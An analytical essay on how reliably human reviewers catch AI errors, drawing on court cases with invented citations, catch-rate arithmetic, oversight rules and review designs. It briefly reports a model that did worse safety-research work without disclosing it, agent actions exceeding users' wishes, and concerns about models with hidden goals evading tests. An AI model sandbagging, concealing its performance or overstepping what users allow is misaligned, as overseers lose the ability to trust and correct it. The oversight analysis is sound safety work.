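So the cases can't support a conclusion about what people are able to find. But oversight depends on both numbers, and *s* is lower for hard errors almost by definition. Some made-up figures show the effect:

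| Error and level of care | Chance of checking (*a*) | Chance that a check finds it (*s*) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case, half of reviewers check | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| Misstated holding, half of reviewers check | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Misstated holding, every reviewer checks | 100% | 50% | 50% |

With the same level of care, reviewers catch about half as many misstated holdings as invented cases. If all of them check, they catch about as many misstated holdings as the careless group caught invented cases.

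The real value of *s* varies by task, but people who do check often miss many errors. The freelancers Recchia and colleagues hired, for instance, did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed defects that produced no visible error, yet felt confident, because they ran generic checks instead of tests designed to expose a particular fault.

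Sometimes the reviewer is looking at the wrong thing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which a coding agent received human feedback based only on what its program visibly did. The agent never completed the full task, because the same visible fault can have many causes in the code. Adding information about the code solved the problem. So a low *s* doesn't always reflect a limit of human ability, and better information can raise it.

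### More care for harder work

Reviewers might check more often when they know that the work is difficult or that a mistake would be serious. There is some evidence for this, since participants missed fewer cancers when Kunar and colleagues stressed the medical importance of reading mammograms.

Looking up citations is also unusually tedious. Patrice suggests that this slow work feels like an obstacle after AI has sped up the drafting. A lawyer who skimps on it may still think hard about whether the argument is right. If so, a failure to check citations would be a poor guide to how well the lawyer evaluates the argument.

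But high stakes didn't prevent the failures in court, even in *Payne*, where a life sentence was at issue. Some lawyers may neglect the harder work too. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of polished filings whose citations are real but whose arguments read as if no lawyer engaged with the record or the research.

Even if every reviewer checks, the catch rate can't exceed *s*. Raising *s* usually takes more time per document, and the search model implies that that much time is worth spending only when a missed error would be very harmful.

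How people use AI systems also affects *s*. Patrice contrasts a lawyer who checks the AI's output after each step of a task with one who sees only the finished product. The second is like a partner who assigns a brief, goes on holiday for three weeks, and first edits the draft six hours before it is due. Pan and colleagues report that 68% of the systems they studied ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, which is closer to the first lawyer's approach. If agents work alone for longer, their reviewers will become more like the second lawyer.

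### Users and independent reviewers

The lawyers in these cases used AI to save time, and checking its output reduced the time saved. An inspector whose only job is to find faults has no such conflict. Opposing lawyers are the nearest equivalent in court, and they found the errors in *Mata* and in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion.

This is a good reason not to apply the lawyers' record to independent inspectors, but it is a weaker defence of human oversight in practice, because the person using the AI often reviews its output too. Under Rule 11, the lawyer who wants the brief finished also certifies it, and the physicians in Biro's experiment edited and sent the replies themselves.

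Independent reviewers can run short of time too. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who decide whether applications deserve patents. After promotions that cut their hours per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. The examiners were trained specialists with no stake in the applications, and AI played no part in the results.

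### Later checks

If human oversight includes opponents and judges, *Mata* and the Sullivan & Cromwell case look like successes, because the errors came to light within weeks.

The court record makes such later checks look better than they are, because it leaves out every fake that the opponent and the judge both missed. Even in the known cases, the opponent's check sometimes failed. In one, the opposing lawyer, Friscia, had not told the court about fake cases in the other side's papers. "It wasn't one case, counsel, it was several cases," Judge LaSalle said at a hearing quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that the judge called it "saddening" that opposing lawyers hadn't read or checked the cases.

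Something similar happened in *Land of the Free*, a California appeal described in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026). The court refused to make the lawyer who had filed invented citations pay the other side, which hadn't alerted the court to them and apparently learned of the problem only from the court's order.

Outside the courts, there may be no opponent looking for mistakes, as when a patient receives a reassuring message that is wrong. A later check also helps only if the harm can still be undone. The Georgia courts could cancel the two orders, but bad medical advice can't be taken back once a patient has followed it.

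### A missing tool

Software can look up citations, so perhaps the cases show only that law firms and courts hadn't installed it. A court filing system that checked every citation automatically would stop most invented citations from reaching a judge, however careless the lawyer.

That is a real possibility, but lawyers with Westlaw or Lexis already have a tool that checks entire briefs. Legal research products alone don't solve the problem. In a federal case from October 2026 that Demir mentions, the author of several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. An automatic check would help mainly because nobody would have to remember to run it.

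Catching every fabricated citation would still leave harder errors, such as real cases that don't support the claim. A practitioner in the Law Gazette thinks that in business law, a plausible but wrong contract clause is a harder problem than a hallucination.

Ding and colleagues explain why the difficult checking tends to fall to people. They rank eight kinds of check by how hard it is for an AI system to pass without being right. Programs that verify formal proofs rank first, followed by tests that run the AI system's code, then physical experiments and simulators. Expert human judgement is sixth, and an AI model's opinion of its own work is last. People rely on expert judgement mostly where none of the stronger checks is available. As the tools improve, more of a reviewer's remaining work will consist of the errors about which the court cases provide the least evidence.

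Removing invented cases could also remove a useful warning. In *Withers*, the invented cases prompted the full citation analysis in which Ridgeway's side found its other errors. If software had deleted the invented cases before filing, perhaps nobody would have looked for the other errors.

### Rare errors and single failures

Some considerations beyond the court cases strengthen the argument. People are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, as the mammogram study found, and a sensible reviewer spends less time checking for rare errors. Employers may also have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as an AI system becomes more accurate, according to an analysis by Bastani and Cachon that Naito cites.

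Better accuracy doesn't guarantee less total harm either. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives while better screening halves the error rate, so the agency makes one and a half times as many harmful approvals as before.

Some uses of AI can't tolerate even one serious error. Suppose an organisation approves 10,000 AI outputs and wants a 90% chance that none of them is harmful. If errors are independent, each approved output must have less than about a one in 95,000 chance of being harmful. If one output in 100 is harmful before review, reviewers must catch about 99.9% of the harmful ones. Even Gertz's senior radiologists fell far short of that. The same arithmetic applies to software, so it is a reason not to depend on any single check, human or automated.

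*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a use of AI in which a later check could come too late. The paper examines a plan for making very capable AI systems safe, in which AI agents would do more and more of the research on aligning their successors, which means making them behave as people intend. The research would end in an estimate of how likely the next system is to pursue a hidden goal. If the estimate is too low, developers could release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

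In science, later work normally corrects bad judgement. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, but the field gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on later correction, because an error may only come to light when it causes a disaster.

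Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could fix that in seconds but might never notice it. They accept that many errors in current AI research are still relatively easy to catch, so their argument is partly a forecast.

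### Errors that training leaves behind

Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes that people notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining errors will therefore be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

An example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model makes 100 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. They catch 100 of the 200. If training eliminates exactly those 100, the next version makes 10 errors of the first kind and 90 of the second, and the same reviewers catch nine of each. The model makes half as many errors, but the number that get past review falls only from 100 to 82. The catch rate drops from 50% to 18%, although the reviewers are as skilled and careful as before.

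Real training is much less tidy than this example, and it may also remove errors that nobody noticed. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that a catch rate measured on one model will hold for the next.

Some faults may not be accidental. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing this. Invented citations are a poor guide to such faults because they seem to be a by-product of how language models learn, and anyone can detect them by looking them up.

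### The version that survives

The court cases show that a qualified person's approval, even under threat of penalties, is poor evidence that anyone checked. LoDuca's signature looked the same as it would have if he had read every cited case. But the court cases don't show that people are unable to find hard errors, or even that they usually miss easy ones.

Ding and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that do research. A record that contains only a decision to accept or reject doesn't distinguish a carefully reviewed result from a rubber-stamped one. They conclude that human oversight is "another verification stage whose reliability must itself be established". *From Process to Evidence* reaches a similar conclusion about lawyers: a certificate indicates that a review took place, but its effectiveness depends on error rates nobody has measured.

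Designers of AI systems often assume a success rate for the human reviewer. *READY or Not* (2026) does this when it calculates how many cases an AI agent has to pass to a person to meet a reliability target. Lowering the assumed rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested for dividing work between the agent and the person sent every case to the person.

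*meta-pipe* (2026), an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, stops at five points for a person's approval. Its developers regard these stops as a way to build trust and leave open whether they make the results more or less accurate.

Tests have shown before that lawyers were too confident in human review. In large lawsuits, each side has to search its files for relevant documents, and lawyers long regarded reading them by hand as the gold standard. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) describes a comparison of search methods, organised by researchers, in which people checked the work of law students and professional reviewers and found it inconsistent and full of mistakes. Researchers later used results from 2008 and 2009 to argue that software-assisted review could be more accurate than manual review, and American courts have accepted software-assisted review for more than a decade. Performance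 was easier to measure on that task than in most uses of AI, because the set of documents was fixed and people could label a sample of them.

A test with planted errors might also show that experienced lawyers catch nearly all misstated holdings when they have enough time. Some warning signs are easy to see without a test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it.

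The argument therefore supports a conclusion about unmeasured review, not about human ability in general. An organisation shouldn't count on its reviewers to catch a given kind of error until someone has measured how often they do, with the time, tools and workload they will have in practice. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* similarly argues that anyone who lists human review as a protection should have evidence that it works. The need is greatest for hard errors, because failures to catch them are less likely to come to light on their own. Any opponent can expose an invented case by typing the citation into a database, but a misread precedent or a flawed safety assessment may go unnoticed for years.

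## Rules and designs that rely on a human reviewer

Lawmakers, courts, armed forces and software companies already name a human reviewer as a safeguard, though hardly anyone has measured how often reviewers catch an AI system's errors in ordinary work. Most of their rules require a person to check the system's output. A few designs also make the check easier to do or harder to skip.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

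Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score people's credit or help judges research the law. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of "automation bias". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

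These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including the three above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list covers AI that assists a court but not a chatbot that a lawyer uses to write a brief, so Article 14 would probably not have applied in a case like *Mata*.

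Competence and authority matter because a reviewer may not know enough to judge an output, or may see an error and not feel free to act on it. Awareness of automation bias seems to protect much less. Dong's raters received a similar warning and still missed more than half of the planted errors.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum catch rate for human reviewers and doesn't require anyone to measure their catch rate. A company might claim to comply by pointing to a training course and an override button, without knowing whether its reviewers find any errors. Regulators have some room to ask for better evidence, because the article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively".

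### Court rules that make the signer vouch for citations

American lawyers who sign a court filing already certify, under Rule 11 and similar state rules, that they have made a reasonable inquiry. Several courts have now specified what that inquiry must include.

Several local courts in Florida had issued differing orders that required filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) replaced those orders with one statewide rule and barred local courts from adding their own AI requirements. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to both lawyers and self-represented litigants, and penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

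Texas proposed a similar rule in June and expected it to take effect on 1 October. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), anyone signing a filing would be stating that they had verified its accuracy, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". According to a comment on the proposal, the rule isn't meant to govern disputes about how to interpret a real case. Judges may sometimes struggle to tell a strained reading, which would not violate the rule, from an invented holding.

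Under both texts, the signer vouches for the merits of the filing only to the best of their knowledge, but that qualification doesn't apply to the citations. A lawyer like McClinton, who let a colleague add his signature to filings he hadn't read, would find it harder to defend himself by arguing that he had believed the cases were real.

California's first draft was much broader. As quoted in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), it would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on any output they used for a client. The bar's ethics committee narrowed it after public comment. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks lawyers to use professional judgement about a tool's inputs and outputs, but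 explicitly requires them to verify only cited authorities.

That remaining duty is demanding for court filings, because the lawyer must ensure that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", which requires checking that each authority supports the claim it is cited for. The proposal isn't final, and the State Bar of California is accepting comments until 12 January 2027, according to its *Public Comment* page.

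Other rules apply only when somebody has used AI. In November 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit required human review of every filing that uses AI, a step Henderson (2026) calls unprecedented in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. Connecticut's state judges require filers to verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and threaten sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

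If a duty applies only when AI was used, the signer may not know that it applies. The local lawyers in *Withers*, for example, did not know that anyone had used AI. Florida's rule and the Texas proposal avoid this problem by covering every filing.

In November 2023, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked the generated text for accuracy. It dropped the proposal in June 2024 and reminded lawyers that existing rules already made them responsible for their filings. The court has since disciplined a lawyer over invented citations, in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), which UNC Law Library mentions. That doesn't prove it was wrong to drop the proposal, since lawyers elsewhere have filed invented cases despite certifying their work.

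All these rules address the reviewer who doesn't check at all. They take courts little work, and a sentence that specifically mentions invented cases may alert a lawyer who had never thought about them. But somebody who signs a brief without reading it can just as easily sign a certificate without reading it, and LoDuca signed his filing under penalty of perjury. No court seems to have published a comparison of filings from before and after such a rule. Florida would be a good place to make one, because its rule took effect statewide on a single day.

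### Military targets and coding agents

The American military relies on a person to authorise the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. Officials have presumed that such software preserves human judgement because a person still makes the decision. The paper argues that the software shapes the options before that person sees them, and that its recommendations are hard to verify under time pressure.

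They propose that a named person be accountable for each engagement and that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The second proposal conflicts with their own point about time pressure unless operators get more time or fewer targets.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) thinks the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. Kahn's best example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. Pilots keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible and monitors the launch. Kahn would rely more on testing, training and rules about responsibility than on mandatory human control. But the example doesn't transfer easily to targeting, because engineers can test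 launch software against a known correct angle, while a commander often has no known correct answer to compare with.

Coding agents present the problem on a smaller scale, since many ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because about 93% of the proposed actions may have been harmless. To judge the reviewers, we would need to know how many of the actions they approved were harmful.

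Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening, which could be a better use of attention. They may also have given the agent harder work that went wrong more often.

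Anthropic's auto mode replaces many of the prompts with an AI classifier that blocks risky actions. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. There is no figure for how many of the same actions users would have missed, so it is unclear whether the classifier is an improvement.

### Whether a reviewer makes a bad tool look safe

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. He also argued that the promise of oversight lets governments adopt faulty tools they would otherwise have to fix or reject. When something goes wrong, the blame then falls on the front-line worker instead of the agency that bought the tool or the company that sold it.

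Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice, before using either. The public would then be able to review that evidence.

The court cases only partly support the first objection, since most of the lawyers who explained themselves hadn't tried to check. The second objection fits Sullivan & Cromwell better, because its lawyers didn't follow the firm's strict verification policy. Such a policy can make access to AI look safe to a firm's partners and clients. But many of the other lawyers opened a chatbot on their own, and no oversight policy had reassured them.

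Accountability is one good reason to keep a human reviewer even if the catch rate is low. The Georgia Supreme Court could suspend the prosecutor who filed invented cases in *Payne*, a penalty it can't impose on software. But a person can answer for a document even if their reading isn't the main check on it. A lawyer, for example, can be responsible for a brief that software has checked.

People affected by a decision also need someone who can hear an objection and change the outcome. For this reason, European data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. A reviewer who responds to a complaint has a better idea of where an error may be than one who reads every file. But this kind of review helps only people who complain, and few defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases respond at all.

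Finally, people sometimes notice errors because of something they happen to know, as Chris Rudge did with Deloitte's report. These discoveries are valuable, but they depend too much on luck for an organisation to rely on them.

Green's objection is strongest against a tool whose only protection is a reviewer nobody has tested. It is weaker when the design gives the reviewer real help, and several designs try to do that:

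| Design | Failure it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic existence check before filing | Not checking; not acting, if the court also sees the result | Time spent on false alarms |
| Cited text shown beside the claim | Not checking; missing an error while reading | Building the tool and getting access to sources |
| Regular planted errors | Not checking; missing an error while reading | Reviewers' time, and the risk that a planted error escapes |
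| Independent second reviewer | Gaps in the first reviewer's care or knowledge | Up to twice the review time |
| Limits on volume | Not checking for lack of time | Delay, or more staff |

### Automatic existence checks

Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen citations at or before filing. If only the lawyer sees the result, the lawyer can ignore it, as Schwartz ignored his failed search for *Varghese*. The lawyer has to explain the missing case if the court's clerk sees the result too.

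Looking up a citation takes few resources. The larger problem is that the database lacks some real cases, since many American opinions are available only behind a paywall. A system that rejected every unmatched citation would turn away people with sound filings, so filers should have a chance to explain a flagged citation before it is refused. Liu and colleagues want free public access to all opinions. They point to CanLII, a free database covering every Canadian jurisdiction, but it doesn't allow access by AI agents, so open-source checking agents can't use it.

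Legal databases also have to keep fake cases out. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis now try not to link invented citations when a decision discusses them. A link could make an invented case look real to the next lawyer.

Software finds nearly all invented cases in benchmark tests, so this design has the best chance of removing them. It is most likely to fail because people treat a clean result as approval of the whole brief, including any real cases that don't support the claims they are cited for.

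### Cited text that the reviewer can check

A court that requires filers to attach the opinions they cite may still receive fake ones. When Judge Castel ordered this in *Mata*, LoDuca submitted text that ChatGPT had invented. The cited text therefore has to come from a source independent of both the filer and the model that wrote the draft.

Worledge and colleagues built this into an assistant for reviewing default judgments, the task on which they had audited the Los Angeles court. For each legal requirement, the software works in four steps:

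1. It retrieves the pages of the case file that seem relevant.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. Ordinary software looks for each one in the original file, discards any it can't find, and replaces the rest with text copied directly from the file.
4. The model writes a recommendation from what remains, and the reviewer can click through to the highlighted passage.

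The third step makes an invented quotation very unlikely, but it can't ensure that the model picked the right passage or that no other page contradicts it.

The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students. Each student received 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys, then reviewed 12 real cases, with at most ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned students to review with or without the assistant, in separate rooms.

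Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average, a relative gain of 6.0%. Averaging the published results for the seven requirements gives an accuracy of about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it, so the error rate fell by nearly half. Students with the assistant also worked 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact. For the balance of the debt, students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors.

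But much of that improvement came from fewer false alarms. In the 11 reviews where a defect should have barred judgment, students rejected 8 cases without the assistant and 9 with it. The gain was much larger for inconsistent amounts, which students caught in 17 of 18 reviews with the assistant and 11 of 18 without it. For gaps in the record of who had owned the debt, each group caught only 3 of 6.

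The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. Their average accuracy was about one point higher than the assistant's, a difference that could be due to chance. So the experiment gives good evidence that the assistant helped the students, but little evidence that students using it were more accurate than the assistant alone.

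It also doesn't isolate the effect of the citations, because no group received recommendations without them. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that provides a little evidence on this. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests that pointing to the source is useful in itself.

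Chanda's physicians often misjudged highlighted passages, which is a reason not to expect too much from linked text. Checking a date or an amount in a debt file against the complaint usually takes less interpretation than judging a medical passage. Checking for a misstated holding is probably more like judging a medical passage, so linked text may help lawyers more with altered quotations than with subtle misreadings.

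### Planted errors as a routine test

Airports use planted errors every day, through software called threat image projection. It inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they spotted it. The airport learns how often its screeners catch the planted threats, and the screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would.

The second effect could matter a lot, since players of the baggage-screening game missed most of the rarest items. But Becker and colleagues found that planted targets mainly help people find similar ones, so a law firm would have to plant altered quotations and misstated holdings as well as invented cases, and keep changing them.

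A firm that plants a misstated holding could learn more than an airport does, because it can record whether the reviewer opened the opinion. The firm could then distinguish reviewers who didn't check from those who checked and missed the error. Reviewers would also get quick feedback.

It takes time to measure a reviewer's catch rate reliably. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. A reviewer who checks five drafts a week, with one planted error in every ten drafts, would need almost two years to encounter 50 errors. Pooling a department's results is faster, but it can hide a reviewer who approves everything.

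The worst outcome would be a planted error reaching a court, so the system should reveal and remove each one as soon as the reviewer approves the draft, before anyone can file it. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, or resent the test. The rate at which they catch planted errors would then be a poor guide to how often they catch the AI system's own errors.

### Second reviewers, human and artificial

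When an AI system identifies someone remotely from a biometric feature such as the face, Article 14 bars anyone from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. There are exceptions for some police and border work. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who simply trusts the first, like the local lawyers in *Withers*, adds no check.

A firm can make the second review more independent by hiding the first reviewer's verdict or by giving the second reviewer credit for faults found. A reviewer from another specialty may also know things the first does not. These arrangements can double the cost of review, and they fail without anyone noticing if each reviewer assumes the other has checked the work.

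An AI system costs far less as a second reviewer. Demir tested language models on 5,314 passages from court opinions, each with the description of what a cited case had decided (the holding) removed. The models had to pick the right holding from a list or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct. Six models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of them.

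Demir then accepted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a second model, from Perplexity, gave the same one. The second model returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. On held-out items, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, and computing costs rose by about 1%. But the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

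Half of the wrong citations survived because both models made the same mistake. Perplexity's model cited a wrong holding in about a quarter of items. If its mistakes had been unrelated to Gemini's, at most about 5% of items would have ended with a wrong citation that both models accepted. The actual figure was almost twice that. In one example, all six language models chose the same wrong holding, so adding any of them as a reviewer would not have corrected the error.

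Stricter settings reduce the shared errors but leave more of the checking to people. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person. Wrong citations then fell to about 2% or less. That may be worthwhile for a court filing, but the people who receive those items still have to read the cases.

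### Limits on volume

The simplest way to give reviewers more time for each document is to give them fewer documents. The Los Angeles court's attorneys spend 2,000 hours a year reviewing 30,000 requests, at four minutes each. At the pace of the law students who audited the court, they would need about 7,000 hours to review them all, or could review only about 8,500 in the same 2,000 hours.

Experienced attorneys would probably need less time than students, so the actual burden should be smaller. Still, a court that adopted such a limit would have to hire more people or let a backlog grow, and creditors with valid claims would wait longer. If a firm capped each lawyer's AI drafts, its lawyers might exceed the cap without saying so.

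Some evidence suggests that more time helps. The unaided students, who had up to ten minutes and an explicit checklist, rejected 8 of 11 cases with defects that should have barred judgment. The court had rejected none of the six such requests in the audit's comparable sample. But the students differed from the court's staff in too many ways to attribute the result to time alone, and in Shaw and Nave's experiment, people without a time limit followed wrong advice about as often as people with one.

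A limit on volume works best with a design that makes each check more useful. The assistant in the law-student experiment cut review time by a quarter. A court could use the time saved to consider harder questions, such as whether the evidence is admissible, or to approve more requests, in which case each file would get no more attention than before.
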